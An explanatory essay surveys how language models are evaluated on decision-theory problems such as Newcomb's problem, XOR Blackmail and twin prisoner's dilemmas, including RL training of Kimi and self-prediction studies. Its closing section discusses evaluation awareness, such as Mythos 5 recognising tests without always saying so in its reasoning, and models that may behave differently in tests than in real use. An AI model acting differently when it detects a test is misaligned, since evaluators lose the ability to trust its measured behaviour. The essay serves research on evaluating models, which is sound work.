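Models' reasoning sometimes shows that they recognise a puzzle. When asked about XOR Blackmail, Mythos 5 named the problem and the paper it came from, then wrote, "The expected answer: No." Its refusal to pay may therefore reflect what it had read about the problem. The wording of the question encouraged the model to recall such material by describing the problem as one "from the literature".

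Testers can also give away the answer by accident. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt names the prisoner's dilemma and states that the equilibrium is for both players to defect. The paper identifies this as a confound.

Running the problem as a program helps with this difficulty only if the model has to discover the payoffs by playing, rather than being shown the same paragraph at the start. The test then also measures how well the model learns.

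### Words and actions

Yang (2025), in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?*, tested whether models act on advice in a running game. Each player has seven horses, numbered by speed. In every round, both players choose an unused horse, and the faster one wins a point. Choosing at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium strategy. Since language models are poor at producing random numbers, the program offered each player a randomly chosen horse every round, which the player could accept or ignore.

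Five models played ten tournaments against each opponent, including themselves. In one condition, Yang told them that random choice was the equilibrium. The stronger models then accepted the random horse more often, especially against each other, but the weaker ones stuck to predictable strategies despite being told. Departing from the equilibrium isn't always a mistake, and the stronger models also did so to exploit predictable opponents.

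The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in older models between predicting another player's move and acting on the prediction. Researchers tried to close it by having the model predict its opponent's move before choosing its own.

For Newcomb's problem, a tester could ask a model for its recommendation in one conversation and have it play `CopyNewcomb` in another. The prompts would need to match closely, because small changes in wording can change a model's choices. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 never cooperated at 100% similarity when researchers gave no source for the similarity score, but it cooperated at high rates from 60% upwards when they named a source.

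### Games against copies

Given the same prompt, a model gives each answer with the same probability whether the predictor is only described or a program has really run a copy of the model beforehand. A real prediction changes the score, so it can affect the model's choices only if the model sees the results of earlier rounds or learns from them.

In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, researchers trained Kimi K2.6 on the results of prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. Each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The prompts truthfully stated that the other player was the same model reading the same text.

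Kimi answered each prompt 16 times, and each answer's score was its average payoff against the other 15. Suppose eight answers cooperate and eight defect. A cooperator meets seven cooperators and eight defectors, so it averages (7 − 8)/15, or about −0.07. A defector meets eight cooperators and seven defectors, so it averages 16/15, or about 1.07. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely, so it makes defection more likely.

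If all 16 answers cooperated, each would score 1, but none would be above average, so training would not reinforce cooperation. Comparing individual actions leads away from the best policy, as it does for Bell and colleagues' learners in Newcomb's problem.

The training also made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to call causal decision theory correct. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential option to the causal one, and two moved the other way.

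Kimi's new opinion depended on the wording of the question. It called cooperation in a twin prisoner's dilemma irrational in 0 of 20 attempts before training and 18 of 20 afterwards. But when asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users typically favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma, Kimi never said yes, before or after training.

The experiment shows that training on real outcomes can change a model's answers to described problems, but not how often this happens in practice. The researchers designed the training to produce the effect with few resources, and they consider it very unlikely that companies train their models on anything so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma.

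The copies were not identical, because each drew its own random numbers. In one transcript from early in training, Kimi considered whether different random seeds might make defection safer, then decided to cooperate.

Kundu and colleagues also had models play each other, using similarity scores based on the models' real answers to other benchmarks. An average payoff of 1 meant mutual defection and 2 meant mutual cooperation. The average was 1.73 when the scores were based on moral questions. It was 1.02 when they were based on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, because the models' answers agreed much less and the models almost always defected.

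### How well models predict themselves

A model facing a real predictor would benefit from knowing what it is likely to do itself. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) measured this ability in *Looking Inward* by asking models about the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, they might show a model the start of a list of animals and ask for the second letter of the word it would add. They then had the model continue the list in a separate conversation and compared the word it added with its prediction.

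Asking about a property of the answer prevents the model from simply answering the original prompt. The models also had to reply without reasoning step by step. Before training, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After GPT-4o was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, its accuracy on new kinds of task rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

A model might do well at predicting its own behaviour only because that behaviour follows patterns any model could learn. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. More training examples did not close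 the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it had not just memorised facts about its earlier self. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may internally work out its answer to the hypothetical prompt and then identify the property of that answer.

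That would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They could not predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of their own response. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted its own behavior correctly 74.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 76.5% of the time. The training also did not clearly improve the models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

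These results suggest that the models had some self-knowledge in 2024, but not enough for most versions of Newcomb's problem. A model that reasons for a page before choosing a box produces the kind of long output that these models could not predict. Current models may do better, particularly if they can reason before predicting.

Kundu and colleagues tested newer models less directly. They showed a model another model's answers and reasoning on a benchmark and asked it how similar the two models were. The judging model did not see its own answers, so it had to estimate them. On Humanity's Last Exam, models rated themselves far more similar to others than their rate of agreement suggested. The ratings also depended more on which model was judging than on which model it judged. But two models can reason alike and still reach different answers, so a high rating is not necessarily a failed self-prediction.

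### The case for prose

A described problem can include things that no programmer can build. XOR Blackmail requires a perfect predictor, and a language model that samples its words at random is hard to predict perfectly. Neal argues that Newcomb insurance, unlike the ordinary Newcomb problem, cannot be realised without a fantastic element, such as a simulation of the player's thoughts. Researchers who used only running environments could not ask about such cases.

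Describing a problem in prose also lets researchers test understanding separately from learning. A learner's low score in a running environment may not reflect how well it reasons about prediction, whereas capability questions test that reasoning directly. Researchers can also ask a model what a theory recommends even if the model rejects that theory, which they can't do in an environment that receives only actions.

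A described problem is defined entirely by its description, so the description cannot misstate how some hidden code works. This is an advantage only when testing what a model thinks one should do. To find out whether a model would cooperate with its copies, a tester has to have it interact with them.

### Models that recognise a test

A model's awareness that it is being tested may also change its answers. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 shows significant rates of this awareness, which doesn't always appear in its reasoning, and that it may have influenced the model's answers about decision theory.

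A multiple-choice question about a perfect predictor is almost certainly a test. A running environment may be harder to recognise as one, but a realistic story doesn't always hide it. One of Kimi's training prompts described two vendors who could hold or slash their prices. Kimi immediately identified it as a prisoner's dilemma and remarked that many similar puzzles "are designed to elicit this cooperation".

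A tester could measure the effect of the format by giving a model the same dilemma as a question and as part of a longer task, each with and without obvious signs of a test. If the signs changed the model's choices more in one format, results from that format would be less reliable for predicting the model's behavior in real use. None of the studies above makes this comparison.

A model that recognises it is in a test is no harder to predict, because a copy given the same prompt is just as likely to recognise this. `CopyNewcomb` would therefore still fill the box correctly. The score would then accurately reflect how the model behaves in tests, but the model may behave differently elsewhere.
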